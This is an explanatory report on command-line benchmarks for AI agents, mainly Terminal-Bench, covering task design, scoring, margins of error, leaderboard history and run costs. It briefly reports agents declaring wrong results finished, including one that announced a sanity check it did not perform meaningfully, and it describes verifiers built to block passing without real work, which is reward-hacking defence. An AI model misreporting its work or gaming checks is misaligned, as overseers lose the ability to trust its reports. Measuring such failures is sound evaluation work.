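# Rates of progress on command-line and terminal benchmarks for AI agents

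## What does a command-line benchmark test, and how is it scored?

A command-line benchmark tests how well an AI system can do work on a computer by typing text commands. The tasks are ones a programmer, system administrator or scientist might do, such as building a program from its source code, setting up a web server, recovering records from a damaged database or fitting a curve to a spectrum. The system receives written instructions and its own computer, and works without human help until it declares the task finished or runs out of time. A program then checks the result. The best-known benchmark of this kind is Terminal-Bench, which came out in May 2025 and has gone through several versions since.

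On a command line, the user types a command such as `ls`, and the computer responds in text, in this case with a list of the files in the current folder. The shell is the program that reads and runs the command, and the terminal is the window where the user types it and sees the response. *Terminal Agents*, a survey of the field (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), notes that nearly everything the machine reports back is text: printed output, error messages, logs, and an exit code, a number that indicates whether the command worked.

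Most people use a computer through windows, icons and a mouse rather than a command line, and an AI system can do that too. It receives a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and receives another screenshot, so it has to work out the state of the machine largely from the layout of a picture. OSWorld, a widely used benchmark, tests this kind of screen control.

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software called a harness runs it in a loop. The model chooses a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next command. The harness also formats the model's input and controls how much of a long session stays in it. Programmers use harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI every day. Every benchmark score applies to a specific combination of model and harness.

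Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) says that the benchmark's own harness was written because commercial ones seemed poorly suited to scientific work: some stop to ask a human for approval, Claude Code accepts only Anthropic's models, and installed agents run inside the machine they may have to repair. Terminus runs outside that machine and has a single tool, a terminal session into which it sends keystrokes. It can write a file by printing text into it or by opening an editor and typing.

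### What the makers wanted to measure

The Terminal-Bench announcement describes the benchmark's aim as measuring how well agents perform complex tasks in the terminal, in the hope that developers would use the results to guide their work. It says that agents of the time still struggled to chain actions together, reason over long contexts and act safely without supervision. It gives four reasons for choosing the terminal: it works in text, the main material on which language models train; it gives fine control over the machine; developers can easily isolate it, so that an agent's mistakes do no harm outside; and people do real work in it, as did many of the popular agents of 2025.

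Agents work through the terminal, but the tasks can involve almost any subject. One early task supplies an unfamiliar encryption tool and its manual, so it almost purely tests command-line skill. Others require chemistry, chess or cryptography. Terminal-Bench 3.0 broadened the range further, with tasks whose outputs include music scores, engineering drawings and formal proofs. A score therefore reflects shell fluency, programming ability and subject knowledge, and an improvement in any of them can raise it.

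### The parts of a task

The NVIDIA study *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of a Terminal-Bench task: an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution.

Each task's instruction is written in plain language. In the simplest public task, hello-world, which *Terminal-Bench Task Design* reproduces, the agent has to create a file called `/app/hello.txt` and write "Hello, world!" in it. The task's settings file lists a time limit of 900 seconds and an estimated expert time of one minute. Terminal-Bench's guide for task writers, *Tasks*, requires the instruction to name every file that the tests will look for, so that an agent does not fail for putting the right answer in the wrong place. Time limits ranged from 6 to 200 minutes in Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026)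 in *No More, No Less*, whereas Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task.

The container is an isolated computer environment that software builds afresh for each attempt from a set of instructions. Every attempt therefore starts with the same files and installed programs, and nothing the agent breaks carries over to the next. The container doesn't control anything outside it, though. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) describes a task from the benchmark's first version that involved downloading a YouTube video. A solution that worked one day might fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots.

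The tests make up the verifier. In the original design, the harness copies them into the container only after the agent has stopped, so the agent cannot read them beforehand. *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task*, by the software firm Quesma, describes the current format, in which a script runs the tests and writes 1 or 0 to a file. Harbor is the framework that now runs the benchmark. Since version 3.0, the verifier has had its own container, which receives only the files the agent submits. This separation blocks many ways to pass without doing the work.

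Romero Calvo, He and colleagues (2026), writing for the data company Scale AI, stress in *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0* that the scoring ignores the agent's own account of what it did. An example from the 2025 announcement shows why. An agent had to fit two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a record of how a material scatters light, but the file gave wavelengths instead of the usual wavenumbers. The agent looked for the peaks in the wrong positions and got nonsensical results, including negative peak heights. It then announced a sanity check but didn't notice that the results were wrong.

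The reference solution is a series of commands that completes the task. Running it shows that the task is possible and that the verifier accepts a correct answer. For version 3.0, the makers also ran a "cheating agent" against each task to look for verifiers that accept wrong answers. A Terminal-Bench call for contributions set the standard that a solution should pass "if and only if it correctly completes the task".

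### One task from instruction to verdict

Git is a program that saves successive versions of a set of files. Each saved version is a commit, and a named line of commits is a branch. In fix-git, a public task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a user has changed a personal website and switched back to the main branch, `master`, but can no longer find the changes. The agent has to find them and merge them into `master`. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) recorded small models attempting this task with Terminus 2, the successor to Terminus, as the harness.

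The model first receives the instruction and the current text of the terminal. The prompt for Terminus 2, which *Terminal-World* (2026) reprints, requires a reply in a fixed format, with an analysis, a plan, the exact keystrokes to send and the time to wait for output. A first reply could look like this (the wording, file names and commit numbers in these samples are illustrative):

```
"analysis": "The lost work may sit in a commit outside any branch.",
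"plan": "List where the repository has recently been.",
"commands": [{"keystrokes": "git reflog\n", "duration": 0.1}],
"task_complete": false
```

The harness types the command, waits a tenth of a second and returns what the terminal shows:

```
3f9c2ab HEAD@{0}: checkout: moving from 81d07e4 to master
81d07e4 HEAD@{1}: commit: Update the front page
```

Read from the bottom, these lines tell the story. The user saved a commit, 81d07e4, and then moved to `master`, which left the commit on no branch at all. All the models that Zhang and colleagues compared got this far. Bringing the commit into `master` was harder. The obvious command copies one commit onto the current branch, but it stops if the two versions disagree about the same lines:

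```
$ git cherry-pick 81d07e4
CONFLICT (content): Merge conflict in about.md
error: could not apply 81d07e4... Update the front page
```

Mavali and colleagues explain that a trial succeeds whenever the container reaches the correct end state, whatever the path. In one attempt, the agent failed with `cherry-pick`, failed again when it tried to apply the changes as a patch, then put the recovered content back in and committed it. In another, it used `git reset --hard`, a blunter command that forces the branch and its files to match a chosen commit. Both attempts passed, though a careful colleague might object to the second method.

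Two other attempts reached the merging step and then lost their progress because of an unsupported rewrite of a file and trouble with the pager, the program that shows long output one screen at a time and waits for a keypress. Failing that late still scores 0, the same as doing nothing. Luck and training both affected the results. Zhang and colleagues gave each version of their model sixteen attempts, and one version passed at least twice while another, trained slightly differently on the same recordings, never passed.

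### The pass rate and its margin of error

The pass rate is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, averaged within each task and then over all tasks, so that every task counts equally. The official command in Terminal-Bench's *Run* specifies five attempts per task. In a results listing on Harbor, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in Codex CLI, scored 1.00 on the task build-pmars, 0.80 on chess-best-move, 0.40 on db-wal-recovery and 0.00 on configure-git-webserver. Its pass rate over those four tasks would be 55%.

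The pass rate differs from pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. One model in the study by Zhang and colleagues had a pass rate of 12.3% and a pass@16 of 23.6%.

Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, so five attempts at each make 330 attempts. Suppose a model passes 58% of them. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in this pass rate, depends on which sources of variation it includes.

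Suppose first that the 66 tasks are fixed and the model's results vary only by chance between attempts. If the model had the same 58% chance of passing every task, the standard error would be √(0.58 × 0.42 / 330) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. This is the maximum, because tasks that the model always passes or always fails add no variation, and many tasks are like that. Among twenty tasks in Harbor's listing, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI passed every counted attempt on fifteen, failed every one on another and had mixed results on four. With a similar split across the 66 tasks, the standard error would be roughly 2 points. Zhang and colleagues held the tasks fixed and resampled the attempts, and found a standard error of 0.5 points for their model, which scored 12.3%. The same formula gives a maximum of 0.9 points for that model.

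If we treat the 66 tasks as a sample of all the jobs that contributors might have written, chance in the choice of tasks also affects the score. If a given model either always passes or always fails each task, five attempts give no more information than one, so the effective sample size is 66 and the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 66) ≈ 0.061, or about 6 points. With the mix of results in Harbor's listing, it would be nearer 5 points. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) reports this wider kind of interval, calculated by resampling tasks. For a small model that scored 4.06% on the first Terminal-Bench, the 95% interval was plus or minus 2.7 points, two-thirds of the score.

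Published margins tend to be the narrower ones. In Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, an overview by another data company, the margin beside each version 4.0 score reflects only how much the score would vary if the same agent took the same test again. Predicting how the agent would do on other terminal work requires the larger margin, and even that understates the uncertainty, because the tasks weren't chosen at random. For version 3.0, the makers looked for tasks of which the best models would solve at most 30%, and for version 4.0 they dropped two tasks that every current model they considered solved five times out of five. A pass rate of 58% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 58% of everyday command-line jobs.

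If two models score 58% and 60%, the gap is six or seven attempts out of 330. With the tasks fixed, the standard error of the difference is at most √2 × 2.7, or 3.8 points. At that level, two equally good models would show a gap of two points or more in about six comparisons out of ten. A lead would have to reach about 7.5 points to pass the usual 95% test, or a little over 5 if each model's standard error is 2 points, the lower estimate. If the tasks count as a sample, the standard error of the difference is usually smaller than the 8.6 points that two separate sets of tasks would give, because both models face the same 66 tasks and an unlucky draw of hard ones lowers both scores. It cannot fall below the figure for fixed tasks, however, so a two-point lead does not settle which model is better in either case. Running each task fifty times instead of five would cut the maximum standard error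 of each model's score on fixed tasks from 2.7 points to 0.9. It would do little to reduce the error from the choice of tasks, which shrinks only with more tasks.

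## How well did agents do on shell tests before 2025?

Before Terminal-Bench, language models failed most of the shell tasks that researchers set them, even though the tasks were much shorter than Terminal-Bench's. The best system of 2018 wrote the right command 36% of the time. In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, passed 49% of the tasks on one interactive test and 42% on another. Some of these failures occurred because many of the early tasks and grading rules were faulty.

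### One sentence into one command

*NL2Bash* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2018) treated shell work as translation. A system received one English sentence and had to produce one line of Bash, without running the command or seeing any output.

Ten freelancers who knew shell scripting collected commands from forums, tutorials, blogs and course materials, and paired each with a one-sentence description. After cleaning, 9,305 pairs remained, with 606 set aside for testing. A shell command has up to three parts: a utility, which is the program to run; flags, which adjust what it does; and arguments, such as file names. The pairs covered 102 utilities, but the file-search utility `find` alone appeared 6,268 times.

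One description asks for the five largest files in the current folder and its subfolders. The dataset lists three quite different answers, of which this is the shortest:

```
du -a . | sort -rh | head -n5
```

The first part lists sizes, the second sorts them from largest to smallest, and the third keeps the top five. Several commands can be correct, so checking a system's output against just one of them would mark some correct answers wrong. Lin and colleagues therefore had three freelancers judge each output and took the majority verdict. They counted how often the full command was right and how often its structure was right, ignoring the arguments.

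The best system, a neural translation network that could copy file names from the sentence, scored 36% on full commands and 49% on structure. Seven systems that Lin and colleagues compared on 100 practice examples scored between 10% and 31% on full commands, with a median of 24%. The most common cause of the network's errors was a utility or flag that rarely appeared in its 8,090 training pairs. Few of the structural errors violated Bash syntax.

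*NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest on the same translation task at a major machine-learning conference. This time a program scored the entries by comparing their utilities and flags with those of a reference command. Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues later tested that rule in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025) on 300 pairs of commands that do the same job, and it recognised only 20% of the pairs as equivalent. Running both commands and comparing the results would be fairer, but Lin and colleagues had left that to future work.

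### Running the command and trying again

In *InterCode*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) ran the model's commands and let it see the output and try again. They built 200 tasks from NL2Bash commands that combined at least four utilities, removing those that would not work in their containers and adding specific file names to vague requests. The model had up to ten turns per task, in a container with files prepared for the tasks.

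The grader compared the result with what the reference command would have produced, using this reward:

R = 0.34 × S + 0.33 × (1 − erf(m)) + 0.33 × c

S is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the last output and the reference output, and m is the number of file changes that the agent missed or made needlessly. The error function, erf, turns m into a penalty, which is 0 for no mistakes, 0.84 for one and almost 1 for two. Of the files that both the agent and the reference command changed, c is the share with the right contents, or 1 if there are no such files. A task counts as passed only if R equals 1. If a question requires no file changes, a model that changes nothing and prints nonsense still gets a reward of 0.66.

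The table gives the pass rates in per cent and the gain from interaction in percentage points.

| Model | One attempt | Up to ten turns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.0 | 48.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 | 46.5 | 12.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 24.6 | 38.7 | 14.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.0 | 24.5 | 8.5 |
| StarChat-16B | 17.7 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| text-bison-001 | 17.0 | 22.5 | 5.5 |
| chat-bison-001 | 17.7 | 19.2 | 1.5 |

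Every model gained, and OpenAI's three models gained most. However, these runs stopped as soon as the reward reached 1, so the models had up to ten graded attempts and never had to judge whether they had finished. Agents doing real work have no grader and must make that judgment themselves. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with two prompting methods that left the decision to the model. It passed 20.5% of tasks when it alternated between reasoning and commands and 28.0% when it planned first, both below the 34.5% it achieved in a single attempt. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole drop.

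One failed run shows how hard it was to get the grading right. The task was to "count md5sum" of all the Python files in a folder and its subfolders. The `md5sum` utility computes a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents. The reference command computes one for each file, sorts the list and prints a single checksum of the whole list, which is not what "count" suggests. A GPT-3.5 model first counted the files and got 4, then counted them again with a different command, then printed the checksum of the last file. Its fourth command was the reference command plus a step that removed a trailing dash from the output. The model's answer matches all 29 characters of the reference checksum that the paper prints, but the run used up its ten turns and counted as a failure.

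### Questions and changes in a live system

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, one of which was a live Linux system in a container. The Linux environment had 144 test tasks. Eight annotators created about half of them by picking difficult problems from 6,000 on the programming forum Stack Overflow and spending about two hours turning each into a task with its own checking scripts. GPT-4 generated most of the others, which may have given it an advantage on the test. The researchers kept a generated task only if its sample solution ran and passed the check.

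In some tasks, the agent had to answer a question, such as how many users had home directories outside `/home`. In others, it had to change the system, such as by making all files read-only except the user's own. Every prompt included a worked example of an agent counting the files in `/etc`. The agent listed the folder, but the system cut off the long output, so the agent counted the entries with a second command and answered 220. An agent had at most eight rounds, and passed only if every checking script accepted its answer or the final state of the system.

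GPT-4 passed 42.4% of the tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 32.6%, and Anthropic's Claude 2 passed 18.1%. The average over all the models was 10.8%, and no open model scored above 15.3%.

Liu and colleagues also found that, on average, 75.0% of runs ended normally, with the model submitting an answer or declaring the task finished, and 23.9% ended because the model ran out of rounds or kept repeating itself. Only 10.8% of runs passed, so in about 64% of runs the model submitted a wrong result as finished, which accounts for over 70% of the failures.

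### Later scores and the move to longer tasks

Westenfelder and colleagues checked InterCode's Bash dataset by hand and found half of it unusable as it stood. Of the 224 instruction-command pairs they examined, 102 had errors and 11 were duplicates. Some instructions were impossible or too vague, some reference commands did not carry out the instruction, and some containers lacked a necessary file. InterCode's method of comparing outputs was also too strict, recognising only 65% of equivalent command pairs. For example, it could reject a correct answer that reported disk usage in different units.

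The later study repaired or removed the faulty tasks, added new ones to make 300 and used a more lenient grader, which recognised 83% of the equivalent pairs. With a single attempt at each task, GPT-4 scored 68%, twice the 34% it scored in the original study. Because both studies used GPT-4, the increase came mainly from the changes to the test. The new tasks may also have been easier, since many came from tutorials and introductory books. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored 74%, only 6 points more than GPT-4 on the same tasks. A different selection of 300 tasks might have removed that difference. Most of the 40-point gap between GPT-4o's score and GPT-4's original score therefore came from the changes to the test.

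Scores on AgentBench's Linux tasks rose little in two years. In *AgentRL* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 36.5% of them in its ordinary mode and 53.1% when it reasoned at length before acting. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 scored 45.3% and 51.0%. The best of these results is 11 points above GPT-4's 2023 score, and the lowest is below it. *AgentRL* used its own software to run the tasks, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the small rise suggests that something about the tasks or the set-up was holding scores down.

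*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) still uses AgentBench's Linux tasks to study how agents learn from recorded sessions. But by February 2026, when Pi and colleagues called Terminal-Bench the standard benchmark for terminal agents, it had replaced the older tests as a measure of the leading models. Those tests were not saturated, with scores of 74% and 53%, but researchers wanted tasks closer to complete jobs. Pi and colleagues contrast Terminal-Bench's end-to-end work with tests of isolated functions, and *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes NL2Bash and InterCode as tests of isolated command-line skills. *TerminalWorld*'s tasks, built from recordings of real terminal sessions, include workflows of more than 50 steps, whereas NL2Bash required one line and AgentBench allowed eight rounds.

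### Did models lack the commands or fail to recover from errors?

These tests were difficult mostly because models had to produce the right command, partly because the tests gave them little opportunity to show other skills. NL2Bash did not let models recover from mistakes, and every InterCode task had a one-line solution.

On InterCode, GPT-4 failed 66% of the tasks on its first attempt and 51.5% after ten turns of feedback, so trying again removed roughly a fifth of the failures. Not all of the remaining failures reflect ignorance of Bash, because Westenfelder and colleagues found errors in nearly half of the pairs they checked. On their corrected test, GPT-4 wrote an acceptable command on its first attempt about two-thirds of the time, even though the grader still rejected some correct commands.

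Yang and colleagues found that success in Bash depended mainly on choosing the right flags and arguments and on chaining commands together, since the instructions often hinted at which utility to use. In their database tasks, by contrast, interaction raised GPT-4's pass rate from 9.1% to 73.7%, largely because the model could look up table and column names that the question had not given. When the researchers supplied those names at the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo's single-attempt score rose from 10.5% to 67.9%. Feedback helped most when the model lacked a fact about the particular system that it could look up.

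Small models had trouble even with the first word of a command, the utility name. Westenfelder and colleagues found that one of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion parameters, assigned the correct utility name a probability about 10,000 times lower, on average, than the words that followed it. Forcing the model to begin with a utility raised its score only from 46% to 51%, while letting it answer freely and then extracting the command from the surrounding formatting raised it to 53%. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the same extraction step raised the score from 26% to 58%. These models often produced a suitable command, but not in the form the test required.

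Agents also recovered poorly from errors. About a quarter of GPT-3.5 Turbo's commands in InterCode's ten-turn Bash runs failed to execute, and the gains levelled off in later turns as models repeated earlier commands or slightly changed ones that had already failed. In AgentBench, however, far more runs ended with a wrong answer than with the model running out of rounds while still trying to fix an error. These models often stopped without noticing an error, so they never tried to recover from it.

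## How fast have Terminal-Bench scores risen?

In June 2025, five weeks after Terminal-Bench came out, the best agent passed 52% of its tasks. By December 2026, the best agent passed 71%. This rise understates progress because the tasks became much harder over those eighteen months. In July 2026, for example, a model that passed 84% of the version then in use passed only 34% of its replacement. On most versions, the best score rose by several points a month.

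The table lists the highest scores on the public leaderboards. From version 2.1 on, each date is the release date of the model or the benchmark version, whichever is later. In the last column, "Terminal-Bench" means the benchmark's own team ran the test, and "submitted" means someone sent the result in. A dash means the listing does not give that detail.

| Date | Version | Score | Model | Harness | Who ran the test |
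|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2025 | 1.0 | 52% | — | Warp | — |
| 7 November 2025 | 2.0 | about 50% | GPT-5 | Codex CLI | — |
| March 2026 | 2.0 | 81.8% | GPT-5.4 | ForgeCode | Submitted |
| April 2026 | 2.0 | 82.0% | GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | Submitted |
| 6 May 2026 | 2.1 | 83.2% | GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | Terminal-Bench |
| 3 September 2026 | 2.1 | 87.4% | GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | — |
| July 2026 | 3.0 | 34.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | Terminal-Bench |
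| 24 July 2026 | 3.0 | 42.7% | Claude Opus 5 | — | — |
| Late August 2026 | 4.0 | 53.9% | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | Terminal-Bench |
| 1 September 2026 | 4.0 | 57.9% | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | — |
| 3 September 2026 | 4.0 | 58.2% | GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | — |
| 22 September 2026 | 4.0 | 64.8% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | — |
| By December 2026 | 4.1 | 71.2% | Copilot Fusion | — | — |

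### From the first release to version 2.0

A group led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute released the first version of Terminal-Bench, with 80 tasks, on 19 May 2025. According to Terminal-Bench's *News*, Anthropic set a record with its Claude 4 models four days later, and the software company Warp took first place with 52% on 25 June.

Version 2.0 followed on 7 November 2025, with 89 tasks. Nearly every leading lab was already using the earlier version, but Merrill and Shaw said they replaced it because improving agents needed harder tasks and users had found faults in several of the old ones. People checked each new task at length, with help from language models. The release also introduced Harbor, which can run thousands of containers at once in the cloud and lets developers train and test agents on the same kind of task.

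GPT-5 in Codex CLI led the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard at launch, solving about half of the tasks (Franzen, 2025). Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2*, a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, lists later records of 64.9%, 69.4% and 77.3%, followed by 81.8% in March and 82.0% in April. The top score rose about 32 points in five and a half months, or nearly 6 points a month.

Part of the rise came from the harnesses. The testing company Vals AI ran all the models it tested in a single harness, Terminus 2. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, GPT-5.5 ranked first in June 2026 with 73.2%, about 9 points below its score in Codex CLI on the public leaderboard.

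### Version 2.1 and the crowding at the top

Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced version 2.1 on 6 May 2026, which kept the same 89 tasks but fixed 28 of them. The fixes alone raised the scores of 14 model-harness combinations by about 5 points on average. Each task could now be solved by at least one agent.

The scores started high and had little room to rise. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench's first listing, in a run by the benchmark's team five days before the release. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% on the same listing in June. In the later listing in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Fable 5 was ahead, with 83.8% to GPT-5.5's 83.2%. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so neither listing shows which model was better.

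GPT-6 Astra raised the record to 87.4% in September, a gain of about 4 points in four months. By then the top scores were close together, with five between 85.8% and 87.4% in Harbor's listing of 3 September. They were also close in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, an independent set of runs. On 1 October, Claude Opus 5.5 had 87.6%, GPT-6 Astra 87.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85.8%, all run with Terminus 2. Vals AI has since stopped running version 2.1 on new models.

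### Harder tasks in versions 3.0 and 4.0

Terminal-Bench 3.0, from July 2026, replaced the earlier tasks with 74 new ones in seven domains. The new set was originally called Frontier-Bench. Some tasks give the agent a graphics processor or a network of several containers. Agents have open internet access but are told not to look for solutions to the task. They are also told how much time they have.

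GPT-5.6 Sol led on 3.0 at launch with 34.4%, and Fable 5 had 33.8%. The new tasks separated the models much better than the old ones. Among the six models that Terminal-Bench compares on both versions, scores ranged from 74.6% to 83.8% on 2.1 (9.2 points) and from 14.3% to 33.8% on 3.0 (19.5 points). xAI's Grok 4.5 fell from second of the six on 2.1 to fourth on 3.0, which suggests that 2.1 had obscured real differences or that the broader mix of work in 3.0 suited other models better.

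Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July and raised the record on 3.0 to 42.7%. Version 4.0 replaced 3.0 in late August, after only about a month. It added no tasks and removed eight: two that every current model always solved, two that models refused to attempt, two whose solutions were public, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. It also repaired about twenty others and relaxed the time limits. Opus 5 scored 53.9% on 4.0, 11 points higher than on 3.0, so part of the apparent jump in scores between the two versions came from the revision rather than from a better model.

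Three models set successive records within three weeks in September. Fable 5.1 reached 57.9%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 58.2%, a difference of one attempt in 330. Opus 5.5 then scored 64.8%. Its 6.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is larger, but still below the 7.5 points needed to exceed chance error by the most cautious estimate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was second on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard with 61.8%, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is third in a later listing with 60.9%.

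### The best score in December 2026

The current version is 4.1. Since version 4.0, a new first number has meant that the tasks or the agent's environment changed, so every model needs a fresh run. A new second number means that only the verifiers changed, so the makers can regrade the saved work. A change in the third number doesn't affect scores.

Version 4.1 should therefore have the same 66 tasks as 4.0, and the two versions' scores are nearly comparable. Opus 5.5's score rose from 64.8% to 65.8%, an increase that three more accepted attempts out of 330 would produce.

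Snorkel AI lists Copilot Fusion first on Terminal-Bench 4.1 with 71.2%, and Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 tied for second with 65.8%. The listing does not separate Copilot Fusion into a model and a harness, so its 5.4-point lead could come from a better model, a better harness or several models working together. For this reason, 65.8% is the safer figure for what a single named model can do.

Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Google's Gemini 4 is in the top three. That is weak evidence about their ability, because the listing has only three entries and may not include every recent model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 across a broad set of tests, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, and puts Gemini 4 Carbon 1 point ahead of Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 would probably both score near the top of 4.1.

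The record rose 17 points in a little over three months, from Opus 5's 53.9% in late August to 71.2% by early December. That is more than 5 points a month, close to the pace on version 2.0. The best score on Terminal-Bench-Science, a sister benchmark built from researchers' own work, rose even faster, from 30.0% at launch to 68.1%.

### Months to 50% and to 80%

| Version | Release | Months to 50% | Months to 80% |
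|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 May 2025 | 1.2 | Not reached |
| 2.0 | 7 November 2025 | Under 2 | 4 to 5 |
| 2.1 | 6 May 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 4.0 and 4.1 | Late August 2026 | 0 | Not reached after 3 |

These figures depend heavily on how well agents scored when each version was released. Versions 2.1 and 4.0 have zeros because they revised tasks that existing models could already do. Version 3.0 has no figure because it lasted only weeks and its makers had chosen tasks that the best models mostly failed. Agents began 2.1 above the mark; they did not go from failing to passing any faster in May 2026 than in November 2025.

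Only version 2.0 started near 50% and stayed in use long enough for agents to reach 80%, so it gives the only full measurement of how long that rise took. The result depends on the harness. ForgeCode's entry of March 2026 was the first to reach 80%. Without it, Codex CLI would have been the first, in April at the latest, between five and six months after the release. In Vals AI's runs with Terminus 2, no model had reached 80% on 2.0 after seven months. On 2.1, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI was above 80% from the first day, but no model in Terminus 2 reached 80% on the official leaderboard until Fable 5 scored 80.4% in June.

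### Do developers report higher scores than the leaderboard?

AI companies usually publish their own Terminal-Bench results when they release a model, and they choose the settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, gives each model's highest score across effort settings, which control how long the model reasons. OpenAI also ran its own models in a research environment or through its programming interface, which can differ slightly from the product customers use.

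Six results have both a score from the developer and one from the benchmark's leaderboard or comparison runs. AI Paper Delta's *GPT-5.3-Codex* cites the score reported by OpenAI on Terminal-Bench 2.0, R&D World (2026) cites Anthropic's on 2.1, and Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026) cites Anthropic's on 4.0.

| Model | Version | Developer | Terminal-Bench | Difference |
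|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.0 | 77.3% | 73.3% | +4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 82.7% | 78.9% | +3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.1 | 84.3% | 83.8% | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.0 | 57.9% | 58.2% | −0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.0 | 55.8% | 57.9% | −2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.0 | 42.0% | 44.5% | −2.5 |

The developer's figure is higher in three cases and lower in three, averaging 0.6 points higher. Six cases are few, but they don't suggest that using developers' figures would make the recent rise look much steeper. On 4.0, all three developers' figures are below the leaderboard's. The leaderboard isn't wholly independent of the companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic and others helped pay for its runs.

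Some developers report scores for models that are not on the leaderboard because most people cannot use them. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 3.7 points more than Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the current Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If the same was true of version 5, the gap may be largely due to tasks that the safeguards blocked.

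Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much such refusals can affect a score. When Fable 5.1 refused a request, Vals AI let an older Claude model take over, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 85.0%. The older models had helped on 23 of 267 attempts, and when Vals AI counted those as failures, the score fell to 79.0%.

### What a run costs

Developers charge for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a short word or part of a word. An agent uses many more tokens than it writes, because the harness resends the earlier part of the session to the model at each step. Terminal-Bench publishes the total tokens and cost of each full run on version 4.0. The last column below shows the cost divided by the number of passed attempts, assuming the usual five attempts at each of the 66 tasks.

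| Model | Released in 2026 | Pass rate | Tokens (billions) | Cost of run | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 37.3% | 4.4 | $2,500 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | 49.4% | 5.0 | $1,500 | $9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 58.2% | 1.5 | $600 | $3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 58.2% | 1.5 | $3,300 | $17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 23.6% | 6.4 | $6,500 | $83 |
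| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 53.9% | 6.9 | $6,100 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 64.8% | 8.0 | $4,700 | $22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 44.5% | 3.8 | $7,300 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 57.9% | 2.7 | $6,200 | $32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 12.4% | 21.6 | $9,600 | $234 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 61.8% | 19.4 | $7,300 | $36 |

In each of these families, the newer model passed more tasks and its run cost less. Among the families that started with a reasonable score, OpenAI's Sol models had the largest fall in cost per passed attempt, from about $20 to about $3 in three months. GPT-6.1 Sol also matched GPT-6 Astra's score 26 days later for less than a fifth of the cost.

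The cost per run fell in the Sol family, first because of a lower price per token and then because of lower token use. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, and GPT-6 Sol at half those prices. GPT-6 Sol used slightly more tokens than its predecessor, so its runs were cheaper because of the lower price. GPT-6.1 Sol kept that price but used 70% fewer tokens.

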